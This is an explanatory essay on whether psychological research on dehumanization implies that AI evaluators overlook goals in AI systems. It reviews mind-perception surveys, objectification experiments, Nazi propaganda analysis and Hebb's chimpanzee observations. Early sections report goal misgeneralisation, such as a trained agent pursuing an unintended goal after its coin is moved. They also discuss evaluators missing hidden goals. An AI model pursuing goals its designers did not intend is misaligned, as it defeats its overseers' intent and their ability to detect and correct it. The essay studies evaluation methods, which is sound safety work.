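# Do studies of dehumanization show that people will overlook goals in AI systems?

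## The argument from people to AI systems, and the terms it uses

AI companies and government institutes employ evaluators, people who test an AI system and report what it can do and what it tends to do. Part of their job is to judge whether a system pursues a goal, especially one that nobody meant it to have. Evaluators usually know a good deal about how these systems work. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, turns text into numbers, transforms them mostly by multiplying them with very large tables of other numbers (matrices), and turns the result back into text. An evaluator who thinks of a model this way may naturally conclude that something that is "just" matrix multiplication cannot pursue a goal.

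Psychological research on dehumanization, the tendency to see other people as less than fully human, gives some reason to distrust that conclusion. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) describes dehumanization as a matter of degree, in which an observer may grant a person some human capacities but not others, or fewer than the observer would grant someone else. The capacities withheld sometimes include planning and choosing. If people overlook the plans of a person they liken to a machine, evaluators might also overlook the goals of an AI system, which is a machine.

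Machine framing means describing or thinking of a target in terms of its mechanism, without mentioning what it wants or intends. Under-attribution means crediting a system with less goal-directedness than it has. Researchers can demonstrate this error only where they know how goal-directed the system actually is.

### What it means for a system to have a goal

Behavior is goal-directed when it adapts to changing circumstances so as to reach the same outcome. For example, two hospital carts might both bring linen to the laundry every morning. When a bed blocks the usual corridor, the first cart gets there by another corridor, and when the laundry moves to another floor, it takes the lift. The second cart always drives forty meters, turns left and drives ten more, and if a bed is in the way, it pushes against the bed until its battery runs out. Only the first cart's behavior is goal-directed,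 though the two behave the same way when the route is clear and the laundry hasn't moved. Neither cart needs feelings or awareness to behave as described.

Training can give a system a goal that its designers did not intend, because it strengthens whatever internal process earned good scores, even one aimed at something that only accompanied the intended outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as competently pursuing an unintended goal on inputs unlike those seen in training.

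Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence about which goal a system has. Two goals may produce the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterwards, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for attributing goals to such systems. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move one step at a time towards a goal square on a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or mirrored the grid or swapped the start and goal squares, as one would expect if the model was heading for the square rather than favoring a particular layout. The model made more wrong moves on larger and more cluttered grids, but that may reflect limited skill rather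 than a weaker goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes much of the earlier safety research for failing to distinguish the two.

One result from the grids is harder to interpret. When the researchers left a key on a grid that had no door, the model still picked the key up in 17 percent of runs. It may have been distracted, or it may have had a second, minor goal of collecting keys, but we can't tell which by counting its moves.

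Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Their example is a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, no route is better than another, and searching looks the same as wandering. If there is cheese and the mouse goes to it, an observer still has to decide whether the goal was this piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. This is a serious objection to any claim of under-attribution, because an evaluator can't overlook a system's goals if there is no fact about whether it has them. The objection has less force where experimenters gave the model its goal, as Arghal and colleagues did in their instructions, and where the competing descriptions of the goal predict visibly different behavior.

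### How observers perceive minds

Much of the psychological evidence uses two scales that go back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In 2,399 completed online surveys, respondents compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked about one mental capacity, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain, or about a personal judgment, such as which the respondent liked more. The answers on 18 capacities fell along two dimensions. Perceived experience is how much observers think a target can feel, including hunger, fear and pleasure. Perceived agency is how much they think it can plan, choose and control itself. People can rate a target high on one dimension and low on the other, and respondents saw God as having much agency and little experience.

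A low score for feeling therefore gives little information about goals. Goals relate to both dimensions. In the survey, "planning" meant making plans and working toward a goal, and it went mainly with agency. Its loading, which is roughly the correlation between a capacity and a dimension, was 0.82 for agency and 0.55 for experience. "Desire" meant longing or hoping for things, and Gray and colleagues found that it leaned toward experience, with loadings of 0.76 for experience and 0.64 for agency. An observer could so believe that a system works toward a goal while denying that it longs for anything.

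The link to machines comes from *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006), which distinguishes two ways of seeing people as less than human. In animalistic dehumanization, observers deny a person the qualities that separate humans from animals, such as refinement, self-control and higher cognition. In mechanistic dehumanization, observers see a person as like an object or machine, and so as lacking emotion, warmth, curiosity, flexibility and individual agency. They tend to explain the person's behavior by causes rather than reasons, as "caused rather than propelled by personal will."

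This sounds close to an evaluator's thought about matrix multiplication, but the two theories use the word "agency" differently. Gray and colleagues put self-control and thought at the center of agency. Haslam counts self-control and higher cognition among the traits that observers deny to people they liken to animals, and reports an experiment in which participants associated businesspeople with automata and also with uniquely human traits. Observers who regard someone as a cold, calculating machine deny that person warmth and spontaneity but may still recognize all of the person's plans. So even in theory, a comparison with machines need not reduce how much planning observers see.

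The third set of terms comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one uses what the machine was built to do, assuming its parts will work properly. From the intentional stance, one assumes the machine has certain information and goals, in effect beliefs and desires, and asks which move would be most rational. Dennett thought the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for an opponent to make practical use of the physical or design stance.

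A person can take the intentional stance toward a computer without believing that it has a mind. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people can take it toward a clock or a car. Refusing to take it puts a chess player at a disadvantage. In Dennett's words, the player may "refuse to adopt the Intentional stance toward the computer, and accept its checkmates."

Machine framing keeps an observer in the physical or the design stance, and with trained systems, predictions from the design stance leave out unintended goals. Someone who predicts the coin-collecting agent's behavior from its intended function will expect it to go to the coin, even if it has learned a different goal. But Dennett also held that people can change stances at will, treating the same computer as an opponent during the game and as a piece of equipment when it breaks. If he is right, an evaluator can know how a model works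 and still ask what it is trying to do.

### The five steps

Getting from dehumanized people to overlooked goals in AI systems takes five claims:

1. Likening people to machines or bodies lowers their perceived agency.
2. Thinking of an AI system as a machine works on the observer in the same way.
3. The reduction extends to goals, and not only to feeling or moral worth.
4. Observers would otherwise credit the AI system with goals, so there is something to lower.
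5. Lower ratings turn into missed goals in evaluators' verdicts.

The argument works only if all five steps hold. Experiments on people can test step 1, and some found that observers credited the target with more planning, not less. Step 3 is unsettled because, as the survey loadings suggest, "wanting" can mean a feeling or a direction of effort, and a study that measures one may provide no evidence about the other.

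The analogy depends mostly on step 2. Calling a person a machine is a metaphor that conflicts with what the observer already knows about people, whereas calling a language model a machine is accurate. An evaluator may learn nothing new from this description, in which case it should have little effect on their judgment. They may also learn something about whether the system could have a given goal, and then changing their mind would be a response to evidence.

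Direct measurements exist for step 4. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Ladak, Wilks and colleagues asked 975 US adults how far various entities can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far they can exercise self-control, and averaged the two answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean scores for 14 AI systems ranged from about 22 for a robotic puppy to 39 for Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. The AI scores therefore have some room to fall, although not a great deal. The participants were members of the public rating systems that included Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, so evaluators working with current agents may well start with higher ratings.

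The same numbers are a problem for step 5. Cicero's score did not differ significantly from a human toddler's, and hardly anyone doubts that toddlers want things and try to get them, so a rating of 39 is compatible with having goals. To learn whether machine framing produces errors, researchers need the evaluators' verdicts as well as their ratings.

### Known minds and uncertain goals

Even if there were good evidence for each step, the analogy would have a deeper problem, because a low rating of an AI system may be correct. The system may lack the goal in question. People certainly have minds, so when observers deny that a healthy adult can plan, the experimenter knows they are wrong without testing the adult.

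Suppose two groups watch the same film of a hospital cart delivering linen on an ordinary morning, and one group also receives the cart's wiring diagram and program. That group rates the cart much lower on working toward goals. The diagram has corrected a mistake if the cart follows a fixed route, but it may have caused one if the cart can find its way around obstacles. The difference between the groups could be the same size in both cases. A drop in perceived agency therefore doesn't settle whether people are wrong about a machine, although it is close to proof of error when the target is a person.

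How a system works can also be a reasonable ground for doubting that it has goals. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models. One gives a different causal explanation of the humanlike behavior, and the other notes that the behavior breaks down when the task changes slightly. They find that both arguments have some force but neither is decisive. For instance, a model that cannot count the letters in "strawberry" may fail because it receives text in chunks and never sees single letters. They also hold that beliefs and desires are fairly undemanding states, which one might attribute to a model while remaining cautious about consciousness. On that view, "it is just matrix multiplication" is not enough to show that a system lacks goals, though a particular system may still lack them.

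### Misses, false alarms and two ways of producing them

An evaluator who has to say whether a goal is present can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Evaluator judges the goal present | Evaluator judges the goal absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System has the goal** | Correct detection | Miss |
| **System lacks the goal** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A miss occurs when an evaluator fails to recognize a goal that a system has, and a false alarm occurs when the evaluator attributes a goal to a system that lacks it. How often each error occurs depends on the evaluator's sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the evaluator distinguishes systems that have a goal from those that don't. The threshold is how much evidence the evaluator requires before saying that a goal is present.

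Suppose an evaluator has seen only films of twenty carts, ten of which seek the laundry and ten of which follow a fixed route. The evaluator says "goal" for eight of the seekers and four of the fixed-route carts, making two misses and four false alarms. After reading the wiring diagrams, the evaluator says "goal" for six seekers and two fixed-route carts. Misses rise to four and false alarms fall to two, so the number of correct verdicts is still fourteen. The evaluator has become more cautious but no worse at telling the carts apart. If the evaluator had instead said "goal" for six seekers and four fixed-route carts after reading the diagrams, misses would have doubled while false alarms stayed the same, and sensitivity would have fallen. A study that used only carts with the goal would record a rise from two misses to four in both cases.

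Only the loss of sensitivity would show that machine framing makes evaluators worse judges. A higher threshold can be sensible or reckless, depending on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm may delay the release of a harmless model, while a miss may allow the release of a dangerous one. Scientists often treat false alarms as the worse error out of habit. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, argue that in the case of animals, this habit cannot justify a preference for wrongly denying humanlike traits over wrongly ascribing them. Evaluators who presume that an AI system lacks a goal until someone proves otherwise have also chosen a threshold, and they need to justify it.

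## Studies of people: who is credited with less planning, and who with more

Step 1 of the argument is that likening people to machines or bodies lowers their perceived agency. This is easier to test with bodies, because an experimenter can vary how much of a body observers see and keep everything else the same.

Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011), in *More Than a Body*, did this with 159 people in campus dining halls. Each participant read a short description of a student called Erin or Aaron, an English major at a New England liberal arts college who belongs to a few student groups and spends weekends with friends. A photograph above the description showed either the student's face alone or the face and upper body. Participants then compared the student with "the average person" on six capacities, from 1 (much less capable) through 3 (equally capable) to 5 (much more capable). Self-control,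 acting morally and planning formed the score for perceived agency. The researchers intended pleasure, hunger and desire to form the score for perceived experience.

When the body was visible, ratings of agency fell from 3.23 to 2.90 and ratings of experience rose from 3.38 to 3.65. Gray and colleagues concluded that observers credit the person with less capacity to act and more capacity to feel, rather than less mind overall. The older view of objectification holds that seeing someone as a body reduces the mind attributed to them in general, which would have lowered both ratings. The drop in agency was a little over half a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily.

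The scales had low reliability. Psychologists often check a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, and many want at least 0.7. Alpha was 0.53 for agency and 0.21 for experience. Gray and colleagues dropped hunger, which hardly correlated with the other two items, and even pleasure and desire correlated at only 0.23. Noisy scales do not by themselves create a difference between two groups, so the effect may well be real, but it is less certain what the agency score measures. The score is an average of three items, and Gray and colleagues do not report planning separately. A participant who took the more revealing photograph as a sign of loose morals would have lowered the score without having any view about the student's plans.

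### Inconsistent ratings and mistaken ones

A student's ability to plan doesn't depend on how much of the student a photograph shows. If participants are randomly assigned to the photographs, the two groups should give about the same average rating. They didn't, so at least one average was wrong, but we can't tell which from the experiment. If both students were exactly average, the correct score would be 3. Participants who saw the body would then be off by 0.10 and those who saw only the face by 0.23, so the more revealing photograph would have made the ratings more accurate.

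Participants compared the student with an average person, so no answer on the scale meant that the student couldn't plan at all. Even someone who chose "much less capable" could well have thought that the student had some plans. The experiment shows that a photograph can change how much planning observers credit someone with, but it couldn't detect whether they had missed a goal.

Three of the experiments used the same five-point scale, and the pattern held across them.

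| What observers saw | Participants analyzed | Perceived agency | Perceived experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, compared with face and upper body | 159 | 3.23 to 2.90 | 3.38 to 3.65 |
| Clothed portrait, compared with naked portrait | 527 | 3.26 to 2.92 | 3.18 to 3.28 |
| Clothed picture, compared with sexual pose | 66, in three groups | 2.92 to 2.58 | 2.91 to 3.45 |

The comparison of clothed and naked portraits is the most trustworthy of these. It used matched photographs of ten people and a longer agency scale, which added communication, memory and thought and had an alpha of 0.83. Observers rated people lower on agency and higher on experience when they were naked. The drop in agency was larger than the rise in experience, so observers credited the naked person with somewhat less mind overall.

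A small experiment with 28 participants is closer to machine framing, because it changed what observers attended to while keeping the photographs the same. Participants saw pairs of young women's faces and judged one woman in each pair on professionalism, with questions such as how smart and how efficient she was, and the other on attractiveness. They then rated which of the two was more capable of planning, self-control and so on, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The same woman scored −0.11 for agency after questions about her looks and 0.13 after questions about her professionalism. But every woman was judged on one or the other, so we don't know whether thinking about looks lowered the score or thinking about competence raised it. A comparison between a mechanical description of an AI system and a purposeful one would have the same weakness.

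Gray and colleagues also tried a purely physical description. They told 83 participants that Michael has double-jointed wrists, a certain blood type and a pulse of about 80, while Jeffrey remembers names by linking them to other words and makes a mental map when he drives somewhere new. When both men walked out of a restaurant without paying, participants leaned slightly towards blaming Jeffrey more, by 0.34 on a scale that ran 2.5 points in either direction. When a mugger attacked both men, participants leaned towards Michael as the one who suffered more. Michael's description is about as close as research on bodies comes to describing a person by mechanism alone. However, blame is a poor measure of whether participants saw goals, since both men presumably meant to leave without paying.

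Only the last experiment measured what people did. Participants believed they were giving a partner electric shocks and were told to give as many as would be safe. They chose 8.0 shocks on average when a photograph showed the partner shirtless and 13.7 when it showed him dressed. Focusing on the partner's body affected this decision, but the decision depended on how much he could feel, not on his ability to plan.

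### Two readings of "like a machine"

None of these participants compared anyone to a machine. Gray and colleagues think people who seem especially bodily are treated like animals, as less able to reason but perhaps more able to desire and feel. Citing Haslam's model, they say that people likened to robots are denied experience, while people likened to animals are denied agency. But Haslam lists "individual agency" among the qualities that observers deny to people they see as machines, and Vaes and colleagues still included agency in that list in 2026.

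The two readings predict different things about goals. If observers who liken someone to a machine deny that person only feeling, they will still see the person's plans. Step 1 then fails for machines, because perceived agency does not fall, and step 3 has no reduction to extend to goals.

On Haslam's reading, the prediction depends on which kind of agency people deny. In the studies behind the model, participants rated how far traits belonged to human nature, the set of qualities that mechanistic dehumanization denies. "Ambitious," "determined" and "curious" ranked high. Self-control and higher cognition belong to the other set, the qualities that distinguish people from animals. On this account, a machine-like person can still work out how to get something done but lacks the drive to take up a project of their own. An observer who thought this way would expect orders to be carried out efficiently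 and would be slow to suspect a goal that nobody had assigned, which is the kind of goal AI evaluators look for.

Haslam's model also separates the two forms by how observers explain behavior. When observers see someone as a machine, they tend to cite causes rather than the person's reasons. When they see someone as an animal, Haslam expects them still to give reasons, which can be desires or beliefs, but to cite desires more often. They would therefore see that person as less sophisticated but still as having goals, just as a dog at the door wants to get in but has no elaborate plan. The results from Gray and colleagues fit this account better than a general failure to notice what people want, since ratings for desire and pleasure together were higher when the body was visible.

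Neither reading has decisive support. The experiment that linked businesspeople to automata fits both, because it measured which words and groups participants associated with each other, not what they thought anyone was trying to achieve. The word "machine" can also suggest very different things. In the medical writing that Haslam reviews, the patient is a faulty mechanism that others repair without consulting it. In the writing on technology, machine-like people pursue efficiency with robotic persistence. Over (2021), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, points out that comparing an athlete to a machine can be praise for perseverance. Observers who think of a faulty mechanism should therefore see few goals, while those who think of a tireless athlete should see a single goal pursued without rest.

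### When the target seems dangerous

Observers may also credit people with more planning as they become more hostile to them. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, studied how Jews were described in Nazi propaganda before and during the Holocaust. They extracted the passages that referred to Jews from English translations in an online archive. These passages totaled 57,011 words from 140 pieces and covered 58 separate months between November 1927 and April 1945. Using a dictionary of 326 mental terms, the researchers calculated what share of each month's text was words for agency, such as "plan" and "think," and what share was words for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy."

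They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941 and fitted a line that could change at that point:

share in a month = b₀ + b₁ × (months since November 1927) + b₂ × (0 before the onset, 1 after it) + b₃ × (months since the onset) + error

Here b₁ is the trend before the killing began, b₂ is any jump when it began, and b₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. If propagandists prepared the way for murder by denying that Jews had minds, b₁ should be negative.

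Before the onset of the Holocaust, the share of words about experience in Nazi propaganda about Jews fell by 0.004 percentage points a month (p = 0.032), while words about agency showed no clear trend. At the onset, agency words jumped by 0.47 percentage points, or roughly one extra word in every two hundred (p = 0.04). Their trend then turned upwards, though this change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Words about intention, such as "plans" and "goal," became more common, as did words about malice. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists were demonizing Jews by portraying them as both morally subhuman and highly capable of planning.

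The rise in agency words should be interpreted more cautiously than the decline in experience words. Landry and colleagues ran the same analysis on passages from the same propaganda that did not refer to Jews. Experience words increased in those passages before the onset, so their decline in the passages about Jews was not part of a general shift in style. But agency words jumped by 0.45 at the onset in the comparison passages, almost exactly as much as in the passages about Jews, so the jump is weak evidence about how propagandists saw Jews in particular. The case for a change specific to Jews depends on the later trends, which went in opposite directions, and on which agency words became more common.

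Perceived threat could explain such a reversal. Someone who fears an enemy has a practical reason to work out what the enemy intends, and Landry and colleagues cite earlier research in which people facing a threatening group credited it with more agency. The German invasion of the Soviet Union met serious setbacks soon after it began in 1941, and Nazi leaders blamed an imagined Jewish plot for resistance abroad and disloyalty at home. Words about threat were more common in the propaganda after the onset than before. Another explanation is that propagandists needed someone to blame. People generally blame those who act on purpose, so portraying the victims as schemers may have given the killers an excuse.

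The plot didn't exist, so any reader who believed in it saw a goal that wasn't there. This is the opposite of the error that the argument about AI systems predicts. A similar effect could make evaluators too ready to see goals in a system they fear. Experiments on harmful robots can test this more directly.

The texts can't show which explanation is right, because the war, the killing and the propagandists' aims all changed within months of one another. The archive provided enough text for only 58 of the 210 months, with far more gaps before the onset than after it, and a single coder chose the passages. Counting words ignores grammar, so "hatred" counts the same whether a writer attributes it to Jews or to their enemies. It also doesn't show what anyone believed, since a propagandist may have written about Jewish plans out of conviction or because it worked on readers.

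Experiments and surveys suggest more generally that a target's role affects how people see its mind. Over mentions research by Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), who found that people who credited sweatshop workers with less capacity to plan, or to feel love or pain, were more willing to endorse sweatshop labor. They also found that thinking about a target's mental states increased morally motivated violence. This suggests that people may credit those they use with less planning and those they want to punish with more. A language model is a tool to most of its users and a possible danger to the people who test it for hidden goals, so users could underestimate its planning while testers overestimate it.

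### Are the missing qualities only the good ones?

Over's main objection is that hostile observers deny people some human qualities but freely credit them with others. Nazi propagandists called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and traitors, which only humans can be. People often see drug addicts as greedy and lacking in self-control, a low opinion of their minds that still credits them with desires. Over argues that psychologists have missed this because their lists of human qualities lean towards admirable ones, such as warmth and rationality. The lists also depend on what humans are compared with. People mention refinement when asked how humans differ from animals, but Over predicts that they would mention greed and spite if asked how humans differ from angels.

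This matters for step 3, because the usual measures of agency also include admirable qualities. The three-item score that Gray and colleagues used combines planning with self-control and acting morally. An observer who decided that Aaron was a schemer might rate him one point higher on planning and one point lower on both self-control and morality. Aaron's agency score would then fall, even though the observer credited him with more planning. A lower agency score is therefore weak evidence that observers have overlooked goals, unless the researchers also report planning separately.

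Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, replied that Over had attacked a straw man. Psychologists in this field, they wrote, claim only that observers see some people as less human than others, not that they literally take anyone for an animal or an object. In their view, words like "spiteful" mainly express moral condemnation, so including them would confuse dehumanization with dislike. They also cite evidence that dehumanization and dislike are only moderately correlated and are associated with different patterns of brain activity. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also thought that Over had exaggerated the claims she criticized, but they welcomed the questions the critique raised.

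The reply is a fair defense of dehumanization research, but it weakens the inference from dehumanization to overlooked goals. If dehumanization is always partial, observers who dehumanize someone may still notice what that person is trying to do.

Over's rejoinder, *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, proposed a way to decide between the two views. If observers see an outgroup, a group they don't belong to, as less human, they should credit its members with less of every distinctively human quality, including spite and jealousy, whereas if they simply prefer their own group, they should credit outsiders with less warmth and more spite. Vaes and colleagues conceded in 2026 that the critique exposes "an important weakness" in measures based on lists of traits. They also describe a later study in which participants judged both how typical each trait was of a group and how human the trait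 was. It found dehumanization of outgroups beyond what prejudice could explain.

### Slurs that raise hostility without lowering humanness

Over's test resembles one that Enock and Over (2023) ran in two studies, reported in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. In each study, 208 people in the UK read voters' remarks about two invented political parties. The remarks about one party included animal names, such as "rats" and "cockroaches," and the remarks about the other were similar but without the names. Participants in the first study then rated party members on 20 traits, chosen so that some were uniquely human and others shared with animals, with desirable and undesirable examples of both. Participants also said how far they would support action against each party, such as cutting its funding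 or signing a petition to dissolve it.

Slurs raised support for harm from 47.3 to 58.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not significantly change the average rating for uniquely human traits, because two opposite changes largely offset each other. Participants rated the party compared to animals lower on desirable human traits, such as "civilized" and "open-minded," and higher on undesirable ones, such as "corrupt" and "controlling." If the list had contained only desirable traits, participants would have appeared to dehumanize the party. The second study measured emotions, such as admiration and envy, instead of traits. Slurs again increased support for harm, from 42.0 to 50.6, without reducing the human qualities participants attributed to the party overall.

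Enock and Over then looked at which changes in perception went with the extra support for harm. In the first study, changes in perceived desirable traits accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in that extra support between participants, and changes in perceived uniquely human traits accounted for almost none. This part of the evidence is correlational, and participants who already wanted to punish a party may have rated its members badly for that reason. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) extends the question to mechanistic dehumanization. Its six preregistered studies first reproduced an earlier finding that people who see criminals as having fewer human traits endorse harsher punishment. They then examined how far the desirability of those traits could explain the link. The conclusion, given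 in the title, favors undesirable character over a lack of human traits as the predictor of punishment.

People who call someone "controlling" think that person is trying to get their way, so they are crediting the person with a goal, even if a defender of Haslam's model would say that the word is an insult and has no place in a measure of humanness. Enock and Over's studies show that a degrading description can leave observers at least as ready to suspect a bad motive. But the studies used animal names and didn't ask about planning, so the effect of a comparison with machines remains an open question.

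### Detecting a mind before denying it

The 2026 review by Vaes and colleagues also raises a doubt about whether findings about people apply to machines at all. They divide the perception of minds into two stages, in which an observer first detects that a mind may be present and then decides how much mind to attribute. Dehumanization belongs to the second stage, because people have to notice a mind before they can play it down.

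Vaes and colleagues draw on four studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain while participants looked at a stream of human faces with occasional doll-like ones. A signal about 170 milliseconds after each picture differed between people and dolls, whichever group the person belonged to. A later signal, which grows stronger when something unexpected appears, usually responded less to the switch from human to doll when the faces came from an outgroup. They interpret this as a sign that participants attributed less mind to outgroup members after recognizing them as human.

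Someone who says that a language model is only matrix multiplication may be at the earlier stage, doubting that there is any mind to assess. That would be a different process from playing down a person's plans, even if both led to the same low rating. But an evaluator could recognize a goal without going through either stage, as with the hospital cart that finds its way around a bed.

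## Chimpanzees described without human terms

The studies of people provide little evidence about step 5, the claim that lower ratings lead observers to miss goals, because few of them examined what observers did afterward. An account from a chimpanzee laboratory in the 1940s is more relevant. Researchers there tried to describe the animals without mental terms, and the staff had to work with them every day.

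The Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology kept 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees, and the staff had observed all but two of them daily for 6 to 19 years. Hebb (1946), in *Emotion In Man And Animal*, describes a formal experiment there that avoided human terms as thoroughly as possible. For two years, researchers recorded what the adult chimpanzees did, hoping for an objective account of how the animals differed in temperament. The result was an "almost endless series of specific acts" in which they could find no order.

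Descriptions in openly human terms worked much better. For example, the staff said that one chimpanzee, Bimba, was friendly but quick-tempered, and that another, Pati, hated people. Hebb writes that a newcomer could handle the animals safely with this kind of information but not without it.

### What the human terms captured

Hebb used "emotion" to mean a state of the nervous system, inferred from behavior, that makes certain kinds of action more likely. He thought words such as "shy" were useful because they summarized how an animal's behavior varied. He did not conclude that chimpanzees have humanlike consciousness.

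The staff call a chimpanzee shy if it avoids an unfamiliar person but not people it knows, nervous if it startles more easily than usual for a while, and frightened if it avoids a specific thing, perhaps violently. A chimpanzee that retreats to the back of its cage when a visitor arrives could be any of the three. An observer has to know how the animal has behaved at other times to tell which, and a list of separate acts doesn't make that clear.

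The difference between Bimba's "anger" and Pati's "hate" depended on years of behavior. Nobody could reliably tell their attacks apart, but between attacks Bimba sought out people and let them pet her. Pati made few friendly approaches and had a long record of vicious attacks.

Hebb also noticed that observers treat very different acts as equivalent if the acts tend to have the same result. This is close to the definition of goal-directed behavior. Suppose a hospital's log of its linen carts listed "took the other corridor" and "took the lift" under separate headings. Every line could be accurate, and a reader could still miss that one cart always gets to the laundry. Evaluators who record each action of an AI system separately could miss a goal in the same way, even if they have no opinion about whether machines have minds.

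One of Hebb's cases shows how an observer can support an impression with evidence that other people can check. In an experiment on avoidance, researchers showed chimpanzees various objects in a box with a hinged lid. A chimpanzee called Soda routinely took the food that came with each trial, moved about ten feet away and sat watching the infants next door. On any single trial, she could have been bored. But she was easily scared, she did this repeatedly in a situation that frightened other chimpanzees, and she still fled from the most alarming objects. Twice the lid fell by accident, and both times she jumped back more sharply than she usually did at such a noise. Hebb had begun with a hunch, and he concluded from these observations that her calm routine was a sign of fear.

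### Where the staff were wrong

The same paper contains good reasons to distrust human descriptions. The staff remembered Bimba's attacks as open outbursts after a threat or teasing, and Pati's as stealthy. When they started writing down how each attack happened, this turned out to be false. Bimba made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, and she fairly often acted friendly until the observer came within reach. Hebb gives little weight to the difference in numbers, since people gave Bimba, the friendlier animal, more chances to attack. He attributes the false memories to something like a halo effect, in which a general impression of an individual affects how people remember particular acts.

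The staff still agreed that all of Bimba's attacks were due to anger. When they saw no provocation, they imagined one. One caretaker said that she was quick to resent "a fancied lack of attention." Hebb found such remarks a reasonable summary of her behavior, but an explanation is very hard to refute when the people giving it can always imagine a provocation. Drawing a person close before attacking also looks more like a plan than a loss of temper, so by attributing the attacks to anger, the staff may have underestimated how much Bimba planned, even though they described her in human terms.

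The staff misjudged a chimpanzee called Frank more badly. They considered him exceptionally friendly and trustworthy, which gave him good opportunities to hurt them. One day he spent two or three minutes getting a firm grip on an attendant's forearm through the wire mesh, apparently in a friendly way, and then suddenly began to bite. The staff discussed the attack repeatedly but never settled on an explanation.

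Hebb mentions Frank to show that the staff did not apply emotional terms to everything. They usually declined to name an emotion, and they simply called one unpredictable animal, Kambi, a "screw-ball." That restraint makes their other descriptions more credible. However, the word "friendly" was supposed to help people predict what Frank would do, and it failed to do so on the one occasion when it mattered most.

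We also don't know how much better the human terms were. Hebb is the only witness, and he gives no figures for injuries or for how often the staff's predictions came true. Nobody compared newcomers who learned the staff's descriptions with newcomers who studied the records of acts. The descriptions drew on up to 19 years of knowing an animal, whereas the experiment lasted two years, so newcomers may have benefited from the staff's experience rather than their vocabulary. A plain warning such as "Bimba sometimes bites after letting you pet her" contains no mental terms and might have protected newcomers just as well.

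The experiment also differs somewhat from machine framing, because the researchers left out what the chimpanzees wanted without describing a mechanism in its place. An evaluator who thinks about matrix multiplication has an alternative explanation of a model's behavior, and Hebb's account provides no evidence about the effect of having such an explanation.

### Which mistake to risk

Researchers who study animal behavior have long disagreed about whether it is worse to see too much mind in an animal or too little. In 1894, Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British polymath, proposed a rule now called Morgan's canon. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the rule is that researchers should not attribute behavior to "higher" faculties if "lower" ones are enough to explain it. Many researchers have used the canon to guard against anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to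 things that lack them.

Morgan rejected simplicity as a test, according to research described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, though people often defend his canon by saying that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. He thought that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer. Clatterbuck and Sober trace his case for the canon to two assumptions: that any animal with a higher faculty also has a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Because these assumptions are about evolution, an evaluator who wants to apply the canon to a language model needs other grounds for it.

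It is also unclear what would count as "lower" in a language model. The canon is most useful when two explanations compete, but explaining a behavior by a mechanism need not compete with explaining it by a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with animals. Researchers often treat associative learning, in which an animal learns to link one thing with another, as the simple alternative to complex thought, but some philosophers argue that explaining a behavior may require both. Likewise, a hospital cart's program might explain both every turn the cart makes and why it keeps reaching the laundry.

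The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that fear of anthropomorphism had produced the opposite mistake. In *Are we in anthropodenial?* (1997), he coined the word "anthropodenial" for blindness to the humanlike characteristics of animals, or the animal-like characteristics of humans. He describes Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water when she saw visitors coming, mingle with the other chimpanzees for minutes if necessary, and spray the visitors once they came close. A strict behaviorist would say that people's shrieks had rewarded her for spraying. De Waal thought it more economical to assume that closely related species that act alike also think alike.

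That argument depends on shared ancestry, which language models don't have with us. They resemble people because they learned from what people wrote, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of a shared inner cause. De Waal's method of treating a human interpretation as a hypothesis applies better to them. For example, once observers suspect that a chimpanzee gives false alarms to distract others from stolen food, they can work out what would demonstrate deception. He also warned against careless interpretation, since a rhesus monkey's grin shows submission, not delight.

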